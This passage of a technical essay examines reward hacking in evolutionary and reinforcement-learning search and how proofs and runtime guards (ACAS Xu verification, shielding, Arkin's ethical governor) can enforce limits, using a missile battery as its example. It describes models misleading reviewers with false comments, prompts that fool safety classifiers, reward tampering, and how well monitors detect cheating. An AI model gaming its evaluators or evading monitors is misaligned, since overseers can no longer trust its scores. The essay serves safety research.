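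Even an excellent reviewer may not be enough, because an exploit with a very high score needs to get through only once to become a favoured parent. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of exploits, and a run produces 92 of them, as Vesper's did on average in one setting. If the reviewer catches or misses each one independently, about five will get through, and the chance of catching all 92 is less than 1%.

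The reviewer is part of the evaluator, so the search can exploit it too. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, which evolves programming puzzles that require different skills. One model wrote the puzzles, and another read them and listed the skills involved. When the search started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely described trivial puzzles as needing advanced skills. The second model copied these skills into its lists, which made the collection appear varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without comments.

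A similar failure occurred in Rainbow Teaming, which evolves prompts that get a language model to give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weakness. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe, but evolution produced prompts so strange that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with useless prompts. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares two answers, which was harder to exploit.

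### Evaluators that evolve too

If a search will eventually find the gaps in a fixed evaluator, one response is to improve the evaluator during the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves agents and their evaluators together. It divides the search into periods. Within each period, one fixed evaluator scores every agent, while rival evaluators compete on separate examples that people or objective tests have already judged. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

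The separate examples keep the evaluators from drifting. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true accuracy on them, and suppose that each measurement of *Q* is off by at most *η*. If the new evaluator has the highest measured accuracy, then

*Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η*

If measurements are accurate to two percentage points, a replacement evaluator can be at most four points worse than the one it replaces. This guarantee covers only the chosen examples, so an evaluator could still misjudge an exploit unlike any of them.

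Iacob and colleagues partly address this by using the agents' own output to test the evaluator. In one task, agents wrote scientific papers and an evolved reviewer judged them. In a comparison system, a reviewer evolved against fixed examples accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In the new system, each time a reviewer was replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted became test cases, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with human decisions 80% of the time.

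The evidence that this produces better work is strongest where an independent test exists. In a programming task, adding an evolved code reviewer raised the share of unseen problems solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. Only other AI reviewers judged the papers, and one accepted 5% of the best writer's papers while another accepted 86%. The higher acceptance rates could therefore mean that the papers were better or that they were better suited to AI reviewers. Iacob and colleagues report how well the agents performed, but not how often the agents exploited their evaluators.

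The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and the system it judges can settle into a shared exploit when they adapt to each other. It recommends tying the evaluator to outside judgements or setting the evaluator against a real adversary.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models, given only the task description, could exploit the evaluators of 323 (16%). Their remedy is an adversarial loop in which one side looks for exploits and the other repairs the evaluator. This automates the patching that researchers used to do by hand after a failed run. It should remove the loopholes that the attacking model can find, but a more capable model may later find others.

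### From programs to controllers

All these systems evolved software or text, not controllers for physical machines. Exploits that depend on the evaluator's own code would not work for every controller. For example, a neural network that can only output motor speeds cannot define a new type of list or search the computer's memory. But if a language model writes the controller as a program, and the simulator runs that program alongside its own code, the same exploits become possible.

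Such exploits would also matter more in a weapon than in mathematics, where a faked score wastes a few days of computing. If a missile battery's program corrupts the simulator's count of friendly losses, the battery may shoot down friendly aircraft once it is in service.

The transaction scheduler's exploit carries over directly, because it doesn't depend on knowing the evaluator's code. The scheduler scored well by skipping work that nobody had checked for. The battery that never queries an aircraft does the same, and a delivery robot scored on its average delivery time could too, by leaving distant parcels undelivered.

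One safety advantage of language-model-guided evolution is that people can read the programs it produces. FunSearch's users noticed a pattern in an evolved program, worked out what it meant and used it to improve the search. Similarly, an engineer might notice a line in a battery's program that spares anything coming from the south, and ask why it is there. Nobody could find that rule by reading a neural network's weights. Longer programs are harder to read, and AlphaEvolve's often run to thousands of lines, but an engineer can require a short program or limit which parts may change.

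## Is evolution more prone to this than other ways of training?

The main alternative to evolving a controller is reinforcement learning, which runs a system many times and makes actions followed by high rewards more likely. Switching to it could avoid the problem if evolution itself is the cause, but not if the cause is the score used to judge the system. There are good arguments for both views, and some evidence that evolution can be the safer choice. Neither method does consistently better in the few direct comparisons.

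### Reasons to expect more evasion from evolution

Much of machine learning relies on a gradient, which measures how the score would change if each weight in a network changed slightly. In one account of Feldt's aircraft brake, a braking program's penalty grows with the force in the cable until the force is too large for the computer to store, and then drops to zero. A method that follows the gradient would make the program brake more gently, moving it away from the fault. But a mutation can jump past the high penalties to a force that is too large to store, and selection then keeps the result.

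This distinguishes evolution from methods that calculate the slope of the evaluator itself, but not from reinforcement learning, which uses the slope of its own network's action probabilities and treats the rewards as plain numbers. Reinforcement learning can therefore also gain reward from a crash or an overflow. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated runner that learned a cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

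Evolution also explores many candidates at once. If 50 separate lineages each have a 2% chance of reaching a loophole, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and selection can then spread it. But the same breadth also helps the search find intended solutions. Some evolutionary methods lack this breadth. For example, an evolution strategy that tests slightly altered copies of one network explores only networks close to it.

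A third complaint is that evolved designs can be hard to understand, like Thompson's circuit, which depended on parts that seemed disconnected. However, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is just as hard to understand. When evolution works on text, the result can be much easier to understand.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method, GEPA, on three tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a language model answered multiple-choice questions. Half of them came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, while GEPA evolved only its written instructions, using a second language model to propose the changes.

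Both methods produced cheating. Among the models that cheated often, a monitoring program detected the cheating more reliably from the evolved instructions than from the reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting the instructions that encouraged cheating also reduced it. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which tilts the comparison in favour of the instructions. In most runs they also told GEPA to look for exploits, but a further test suggests that the instructions are easier to monitor even when GEPA isn't told to do so.

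Readable instructions can still have effects that nobody expects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that had to find defects and explain them. One change to its instructions raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

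### Reasons to blame the objective

Skalse and colleagues give the most general argument that the optimiser is not the cause. They ask when a designer can safely optimise one reward function in place of another. They assume nothing about how the search moves from one controller to the next, so their result applies to both evolution and reinforcement learning.

Two reward functions are called *hackable* if they rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders. Suppose a missile battery's engineers consider hitting one friendly aircraft as bad as letting 100 attackers through, but the score they encode subtracts only 50 points for it. The table compares two controllers' averages per mission.

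| Controller | Attackers stopped | Friendly aircraft hit | Intended score | Encoded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.10 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 83 | 0.14 | 69 | 76 |

B has the higher encoded score, although the engineers would prefer A. Any method that moves from A to B raises that score and makes the battery worse.

Raising the encoded penalty to 90 would correct the ranking of these two controllers. But a third controller that stopped 83.8 attackers and hit 0.14 friends would then beat A by 71.2 to 71, although its intended score would be only 69.8. If the possible controllers include every small trade-off between stopping attackers and hitting friends, any penalty other than exactly 100 will misrank some pair.

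The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the possible controllers include an *open set*, which roughly means one controller together with all those whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. Then two reward functions can avoid ever ranking a pair in opposite orders only if

- they rank all the controllers identically, or
- at least one of them gives every controller the same value.

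The proof depends on the fact that a controller's value is a weighted sum:

*value = sum over all situations and actions of (reward × expected number of times the controller takes that action in that situation)*

If the designer discounts future rewards, the expected numbers give less weight to later actions. Because the sum is linear, if two reward functions rank controllers differently, some small adjustment to a controller raises its value under one and lowers it under the other. Any open set of controllers contains two that differ by such an adjustment. The same is true among controllers that score close to the maximum, because they also include an open set.

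The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A filter that cancels a whole evaluation after one breach meets these assumptions only if the situation includes a record of what has happened so far.

It also does not cover a finite set of controllers, such as the 256 possible eight-bit strings in the first robot example. With a finite set, a cruder score can be safe. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot's owner wants it to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one. A score that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

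Skalse and colleagues state that for any finite set with at least two controllers that behave differently, some safe score exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the controllers' expected action counts not all lie on a single line, which rules out any set of just two controllers. If the intended score ranks controller A above controller B, a second score can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, so it is equivalent, hackable or constant. Even with more controllers, the result shows only that a safe substitute exists, and the designer's own score may not be one.

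The same paper extends the argument to simulators. If the set of controllers includes an open set, an imperfect simulator will rank some pair in the wrong order, unless it ranks all the controllers correctly or gives them all the same score. This result also holds for any training method.

The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the harm will be large. In the table, moving from A to B loses only one point. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable score is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, hacking occurs only if the controller that maximises the encoded score does worse on the intended score than a reference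 controller, such as the one already in use.

Experiments with reinforcement learning confirm that this kind of failure can occur without evolution. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards by hand for several tasks and tested whether optimising them led to reward hacking. It did in five of nine cases.

A flawed objective makes cheating possible, but two systems trained on the same faulty score may cheat at different rates because their models or training methods differ.

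### Where evolution may be safer

An evolutionary search can keep many different solutions, some of which may solve the task as intended even when cheating scores higher. Nilsen (2021) tested this idea in two small grid worlds for a University of Oslo master's thesis, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*.

In one, a simulated agent has to water tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns points for each plant that appears to be watered. If it stands on a particular square, all the plants appear watered, even the dry ones. Standing there earns up to 54 points, while agents that water the plants properly generally earn about 15.

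In the other, the agent is meant to push a diamond into a goal area, for a score of 93. It can earn up to 300 by visiting a square that reverses the penalty for rocks and then pushing the rocks in as well. A hidden safety score counts only what the agent achieved in the intended way.

Nilsen ran four algorithms ten times each, with a million evaluations per run. One was NEAT, which evolves the connections and weights of neural networks and selects them by score. The other three are designed to produce variety: novelty search, MAP-Elites, and novelty search with local competition, a version of novelty search that also uses the score.

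In the diamond world, NEAT lost the safe solutions. The best safety score in its population fell to 0, and the average fell to about −50. MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition both ended all ten runs with a perfect safe solution, but much of their population was tampering. In the tomato world, where tampering is easier than watering the plants, the three algorithms designed to produce variety kept some candidates that watered plants, but did not reliably keep the best ones.

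These results depended on how the algorithm measured variety. Nilsen first used descriptions designed for each task, such as the final positions of the diamond and rocks, and then tried a general description based on the agent's actions. With the general description, every candidate from novelty search with local competition in the tomato world ended up tampering, though the candidates took different routes to the same square.

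The thesis shows that a search for variety can preserve safe candidates that an ordinary search discards. The designer still has to recognise the safe candidate, because picking the highest scorer would select a cheat. The thesis does not show that evolution is safer than reinforcement learning, because Nilsen did not run reinforcement learning for comparison.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did compare evolution with reinforcement learning. Their evolution strategy fine-tunes language models with billions of weights. In each round, it makes 30 copies of the model, adds small random changes to all the weights of each copy and scores the copies. It then updates the original:

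*new weights = old weights + α × average of (relative score × random change)*

*α* sets the step size, and a copy's relative score is positive if the copy did better than average. The model therefore moves towards changes that helped and away from those that did not.

To compare side effects, they trained a model with seven billion weights to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of the shortest correct answer. For the question "What is the capital of France?", any five characters would get the same reward as "Paris".

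The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Designers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The table gives averages over four runs, excluding models that had hacked the reward.

| Method | Drift penalty | Score | Drift from original model | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
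| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | no |
| Evolution strategy, smaller changes | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | no |
| Evolution strategy, larger changes | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | no |

With little or no drift penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although it had no drift penalty and scored just as well.

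Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because an evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model. Suppose a copy scores zero if its solution fails. An exploit that earns 100 points but works in only 10% of the copies averages 10. An honest solution that earns 60 and works in 90% of them averages 54, so the search moves towards the honest solution. But an exploit that earns 100 and works in 90% of the copies averages 90, so the search moves towards the exploit instead.

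If this explanation is right, evolution strategies resist fragile exploits but not sturdy ones. The missile battery that never queries an aircraft is a sturdy exploit, because many different settings produce it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also used an evolution strategy when they found the Q\*bert bug. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for their broader account of why the two methods behave differently.

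The experiment was also very small, with two training questions and eight test questions. A moderate drift penalty was enough to stop GRPO from hacking.

Follow-up studies have mainly examined how well the method performs and what else it changes, so they do not replicate the result on hacking. Qiu and colleagues had reported a large lead over GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), the evolution strategy came within three or four percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises evidence that evolution strategies make small models forget more earlier abilities than GRPO does. If that is right, fine-tuning might also weaken limits that a model had learned earlier. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the forgetting result came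 from one model, one training task and one test of other abilities, with so little training data that the model may have overfitted.

### The same loopholes under both methods

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). It uses 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes strategies for scoring well under a set of rules. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations, with later amendments removed to reopen known loopholes. Another 20 contain invented loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented loopholes to fictional worlds.

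When a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch forbidding it, and later strategies that violated the patch earned nothing. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights after each round. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, kept the model fixed and used it to combine and alter the best strategies so far. Liu and colleagues also drew strategies from the unchanged model, with no learning between attempts. Each method had 60 attempts per setting. The table gives the average share of known loopholes each method found.

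| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |

Reinforcement learning found more loopholes than evolution in the real regulations, while evolution found more in the fictional worlds. The two methods found almost the same number of invented loopholes. Repeated sampling did about as well as evolution in two of the three groups, which means many of the loopholes required little optimisation of either kind.

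For the real regulations, another language model rated the evolved strategies as less feasible than those from reinforcement learning (1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8). It also rated the evolved strategies as more harmful if carried out, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to implausible, made-up details. The loopholes that reinforcement learning found survived longer as patches accumulated.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes in reinforcement learning by up to 20, which delayed the first successful exploit but barely reduced the share of loopholes found. As with the missile battery, a larger penalty has no effect on a strategy that never triggers it.

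### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison between evolution and another training method needs the same evaluator, starting point and permitted actions for both. It also needs equal computing resources, because a longer search has more chances to find a loophole.

Optimisation strength is harder to match. Suppose one method reaches an encoded score of 90 and breaks the intended rule in 30% of runs, while another reaches 70 and breaks it in 10%. The second might be safer, or it might not have got far enough to find the loophole. A fairer test would also measure how often the first method broke the rule when its score was 70. The same problem arises with Ishibashi and colleagues' finding that a stronger model exploited its evaluator more often, since that model was also better at the task.

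| Comparison | Evaluator | Computing resources | Strength of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues (shorter answers) | Same | Same number of answers per question | Similar final scores |
| Liu and colleagues (loopholes in rules) | Same at first, then each method accumulates its own patches | 60 strategies each, but only reinforcement learning also updates the weights | Not matched |
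| Biddulph and Carroll (readability) | Same | Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model | Compared at similar rates of cheating |

Qiu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, and their result favours evolution, but it comes from one tiny task. Liu and colleagues cover far more settings, with mixed results. Biddulph and Carroll measure how easily a monitor detects cheating, not how readily each method produces it. All three studies used language models, and the evolutionary methods in the last two had a language model write the changes, so we can infer little from them about random mutations to a robot's controller.

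Wahi argues that no ranking of training methods by risk holds in every case, because the risk depends on where the evaluator's errors lie and which behaviours a method can reach. A method that moves far from its starting point may find nothing to exploit, while a small change can be enough if a loophole is nearby. Evolution might therefore be more dangerous for Feldt's aircraft brake, where a jump reaches the fault, but safer when an exploit works only with very precise weights.

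To settle the question for a missile battery, engineers could train the same neural network by both methods in a simulator with several known loopholes. They would give each method the same number of simulated raids, repeat the training many times and compare the losses of friendly aircraft at equal encoded scores. The result may depend on the type of loophole, so they would need to include both fragile and sturdy exploits, and both faults that a search can approach gradually and faults it can reach only by a jump.

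## Can proof or a separate guard guarantee the limit?

Changing the training method does not close the loopholes in a rule, and testing cannot show that a weapon will never fire at its own side. Engineers can instead try to prove that a controller obeys the rule in every possible case. This is easier if they evolve the controller in a simple form. They can also add a runtime guard, which blocks forbidden actions whatever the controller does. Both methods can give guarantees, but only for a rule that a computer can check with the information it has.

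### Does Rice's theorem rule out proof?

People sometimes object that nobody can verify what a program will do, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a battery's control program would ever fire at a friendly aircraft. If one existed, an engineer could use it to find out whether any unrelated program ever finishes. The engineer would write a controller that runs the program and then fires at a friendly aircraft if the program finishes, and use the checker to find out whether that controller would ever fire. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

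A proof about a particular controller is still possible. Engineers need to verify only the one they intend to use, and they can reject any that they fail to verify. Many controllers are also bounded, and for these there is a method that always gives the right answer. A typical neural network, for example, always stops after a fixed number of calculations. The obstacle for these controllers is the amount of computing the proof takes.

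### How to verify a neural network

Much of the research on verifying networks has used ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype in *Reluplex*. Its developers had first stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might be too much for the computers on an aircraft. They then replaced the table with 45 trained neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes. These networks weren't evolved, but verification uses only the finished weights, so it would work the same way on evolved ones.

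Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose safe vertical separation.

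A network contains 300 ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. To verify a rule, a program looks for any input in a stated range that would produce a forbidden output. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works. Suppose its input *x* is between −1 and 1, and a battery fires if the output is above 1.5:

*output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)*

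Each of the two terms is between 0 and 1, so a rough calculation shows only that the output is at most 2, which does not rule out firing. The program then splits the problem into cases. If *x* is positive, the second term is zero and the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, the first term is zero and the output is −*x*. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the battery never fires. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs, and testing could try only some of them.

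With 300 ReLUs, there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, checks a ReLU's two cases separately only when it cannot make progress otherwise. They often found that doing this for about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could verify all of these networks efficiently would therefore also solve thousands of other hard problems efficiently, and nobody has found such a method. Some networks can still be easy to verify.

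### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some of them on dozens of networks, for a total of 171 checks. It proved that the property held in 130 cases, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, it proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

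Thirty-five of the violations were of one property, which required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks broke this rule because they tend to repeat their previous advice. That behaviour proved acceptable on further examination, so the mistake was in the property. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the original table, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

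Verification is now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verification programs. Three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47.

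Two programs also settled all 80 questions about whether a network keeps a simulated four-rotor drone stable. Another small network modelled the physics of flight, so the proofs do not remove the reality gap. Networks that classify images were harder to check. The best program settled 38 of 60 questions chosen to range from easy to very hard.

The verification programs can make mistakes too. In the main part of the contest, Ladner and colleagues recorded one answer from the winning program that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from the program in fourth place. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a correct proof about a network's exact mathematics may not hold for the network in use, because computers round numbers and can add them in different orders.

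### From correct advice to a safe flight

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, and whether its advice does so depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the prototype networks together with the aircraft's motion. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, and the drone followed all advice immediately.

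They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no safe separation in altitude. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each group, one second at a time, to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it.

Within a minute, they found encounters in which the networks allowed a near-collision. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind, and the networks' advice turned it back into that path. Proofs about the advice in single situations, such as those from Reluplex, had not ruled this out.

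Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. Sets of 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 near-collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and most sets contained none when their altitudes were converging.

Bak and Tran proved that a modified system was safe within a narrow range of speeds. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before the networks received them, which made the system behave like a large table. This version never allowed a near-collision when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a near-collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

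Even the successful proof encoded a looser limit than the intended one, because it checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. This calculation does not show that the system allows such an encounter. Bak and Tran say their analysis could be extended to continuous time.

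### Proving the friendly-target rule

For the missile battery, engineers could try to prove that the firing signal stays below its threshold whenever an aircraft's label is "friendly". If the network is small, current programs could probably prove or disprove this quickly. A proof would cover situations that tests may never reach. For example, a battery that never sends a query never receives a "friendly" label during testing, so the tests can't show how it would respond to one.

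Trying to prove the limit can also expose a shortcut that works only in the test raids. Suppose the engineers ask whether the battery ever fires at an unidentified aircraft, and allow any direction of approach. If the controller holds fire only for aircraft from the south, the verification program would return a counterexample, such as an unidentified aircraft from the north. Tests would reveal this only if the engineers thought to vary the direction, but for a proof they have to state which directions it covers, and they would naturally include all of them.

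But these rules concern labels. Proving a rule about the aircraft themselves, such as "no friendly aircraft is ever lost", requires a mathematical model of radios, missiles and flight paths, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. If the battery uses a camera, the engineers also have no way to list every combination of pixels that shows a friendly aircraft. People who verify image networks therefore usually check something narrower, such as whether small changes to a particular picture could change its label.

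AI made computer-checked proofs much easier to produce in 2026. A computer checks every step of such a proof, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. AI also helps to build the verification programs. An AI system wrote the code for Vibecheck from a person's instructions, and the program came second in the 2026 contest with no recorded errors in the main part. Engineers can now verify more candidates and larger programs, but they still need the right specification. For example, a proof that a battery never fires at an aircraft labelled "friendly" can be valid even if the battery never sends aircraft a request to identify themselves. The battery could then shoot down friendly aircraft because they were never labelled.

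### Evolving rules that people can read

Engineers can make checking easier by evolving only controllers of a simple form. One such form is the genetic fuzzy tree, which Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch (2015) introduced in *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control*. They used it to control a simulated squadron of armed drones that had to destroy targets while defending itself with lasers and missiles.

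Fuzzy logic sorts sensor readings into overlapping categories, such as "few" and "many", and applies if-then rules to them. If two inputs have three categories each, there are nine combinations. A string of nine digits, such as 012123133, can list the conclusion for each combination. A genetic algorithm can evolve both this string and the boundaries of the categories.

A single fuzzy system for the squadron's whole task would have needed a string of about 658 trillion digits. Ernest and colleagues divided the task among eight small systems, each making one kind of decision, which reduced the string to 448 digits. An operator can read the resulting rules. Even perfectly trained, the eight systems together can never outperform a perfectly trained single system, but the single system was far too large to train.

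A restricted form can exclude good behaviour as well as bad. The squadron kept dying because it saved ammunition unnecessarily, firing one shot at an incoming missile even when it had plenty left and was about to leave the combat area. Each shot had a 90% chance of success. Against six missiles, with no time for a second attempt, one shot at each gives a 53% chance of stopping them all, while two shots at each give 94%. Ernest and colleagues solved the problem by adding a component that sets how freely to use ammunition based on the time left and the known threats.

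Readable rules also do not make up for a missing limit. The squadron earned 10 points for destroying a threat, 20 for a main target and 100 for completing the mission, and lost 40 if a drone was destroyed. The score had no term for harm to friendly forces or bystanders, so selection did not favour rules that protect them.

But designers can write some of the rules themselves and keep evolution from changing them. Ernest and colleagues did this with the rule that the drone uses its missiles if its laser is unavailable, and vice versa. A battery's engineers could likewise fix the rule "if the label is 'friendly', hold fire". It would have to override all the others, because a fuzzy system normally blends the conclusions of every rule that partly applies.

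An engineer reading the rest of the rules might notice one that tells the battery to fire at unidentified aircraft. A rule that makes it query aircraft before they are in radio range would be harder to spot. "If the aircraft is far away, send a query" looks prudent to anyone who does not know how far the radio reaches.

Ernest, Carroll and colleagues (2016) later applied genetic fuzzy systems to simulated dogfights in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*. In *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020) applied formal verification to a system for a drone that has to reach a target inside a safety corridor. Research Outreach describes related safety specifications by Arnett's team for a learned controller that must keep a drone within virtual walls. Such a corridor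 is well suited to proof because the designer sets its walls as coordinates, but coordinates can't separate friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

### Guards that switch or block

Engineers can use a runtime guard without understanding the evolved controller. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complicated controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

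Suppose a robot with a top speed of 3 metres per second must not cross a line. Its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, so it needs up to 3² ÷ (2 × 3) = 1.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the robot can travel up to 0.3 metres between checks. The monitor therefore applies the brakes if the robot is less than 1.8 metres from the line at a check.

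The robot will then always stop in time, even if its evolved controller drives straight at the line. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic and does not involve the controller's weights. But it assumes that the sensors work and the brakes keep their full force.

*Shielding* applies a similar idea to a controller that chooses from a list of actions. Before the machine goes into use, a computer works out from a model which actions are safe:

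1. Mark every situation that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every situation in which all the available actions could lead to a marked one.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to mark.
4. During use, block any action that could lead to a marked situation.

Repeating step 2 matters because an action can be harmless when the machine takes it and still make a later breach unavoidable. Firing a missile that nobody can recall is an example. If the missile takes 10 seconds to arrive and friendly aircraft fly at up to 300 metres per second, an aircraft 3 kilometres from the point of impact at launch could be there when the missile explodes. The shield therefore has to block the shot if any friendly aircraft is within 3 kilometres, plus the radius of the explosion, of that point. This rule protects aircraft alongside the target, but it also blocks many shots that would have harmed nobody.

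A guard needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot can brake, and a weapons battery can hold its fire, although that may let an attacker through. A drone in flight cannot simply switch off its motors, because it would fall.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in 2009. This guard sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and examines every lethal action before the robot carries it out. It contains prohibitions and obligations that people wrote in logical form, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

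The robot may fire only if the target's identity is certain enough, the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor then searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with as little collateral harm as possible. It blocks the attack if the expected collateral harm is too great relative to the target's military importance.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, which its limit on harm allowed. The tests used hypothetical weapons figures and showed that the logic worked as designed.

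The design assumes that a robot can tell targets apart accurately and measure how certain it is, despite the confusion of war. Arkin's team called this a major assumption, but believed that robots would eventually be able to do it. Even if a robot measures its certainty correctly, a threshold of 99% allows up to one mistaken target in every 100.

### What a guard can guarantee for friendly aircraft

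A guard can ensure that a battery never fires at an aircraft labelled "friendly", if the guard works and the controller has no other way to fire. The strict filter in the air-defence example enforced the same rule, so that rule leaves the same loopholes here. A stronger rule would let the battery fire only if a query within radio range has gone unanswered and no known friendly aircraft could be caught in the explosion. The table shows which failures each rule would prevent if a guard enforced it perfectly.

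| What the battery does | "Never fire at a 'friendly' label" | "Query within range first, and keep the area clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at an aircraft labelled "friendly" | prevented | prevented |
| Fires without sending a query | not prevented | prevented |
| Sends the query too early to get a reply | not prevented | prevented |
| Hits a hostile aircraft with a friendly one alongside | not prevented | prevented if the guard knows where the friendly one is |
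| Spares only aircraft from the south | not prevented | prevented if the friendly aircraft's radio works |
| Fires at a friendly aircraft with a broken radio | not prevented | not prevented |

The stronger rule works only if the evolved controller cannot influence the information the guard receives. If the controller decides when to send queries and reports the results, it can still affect the labels, so the guard should send its own queries and use its own sensors.

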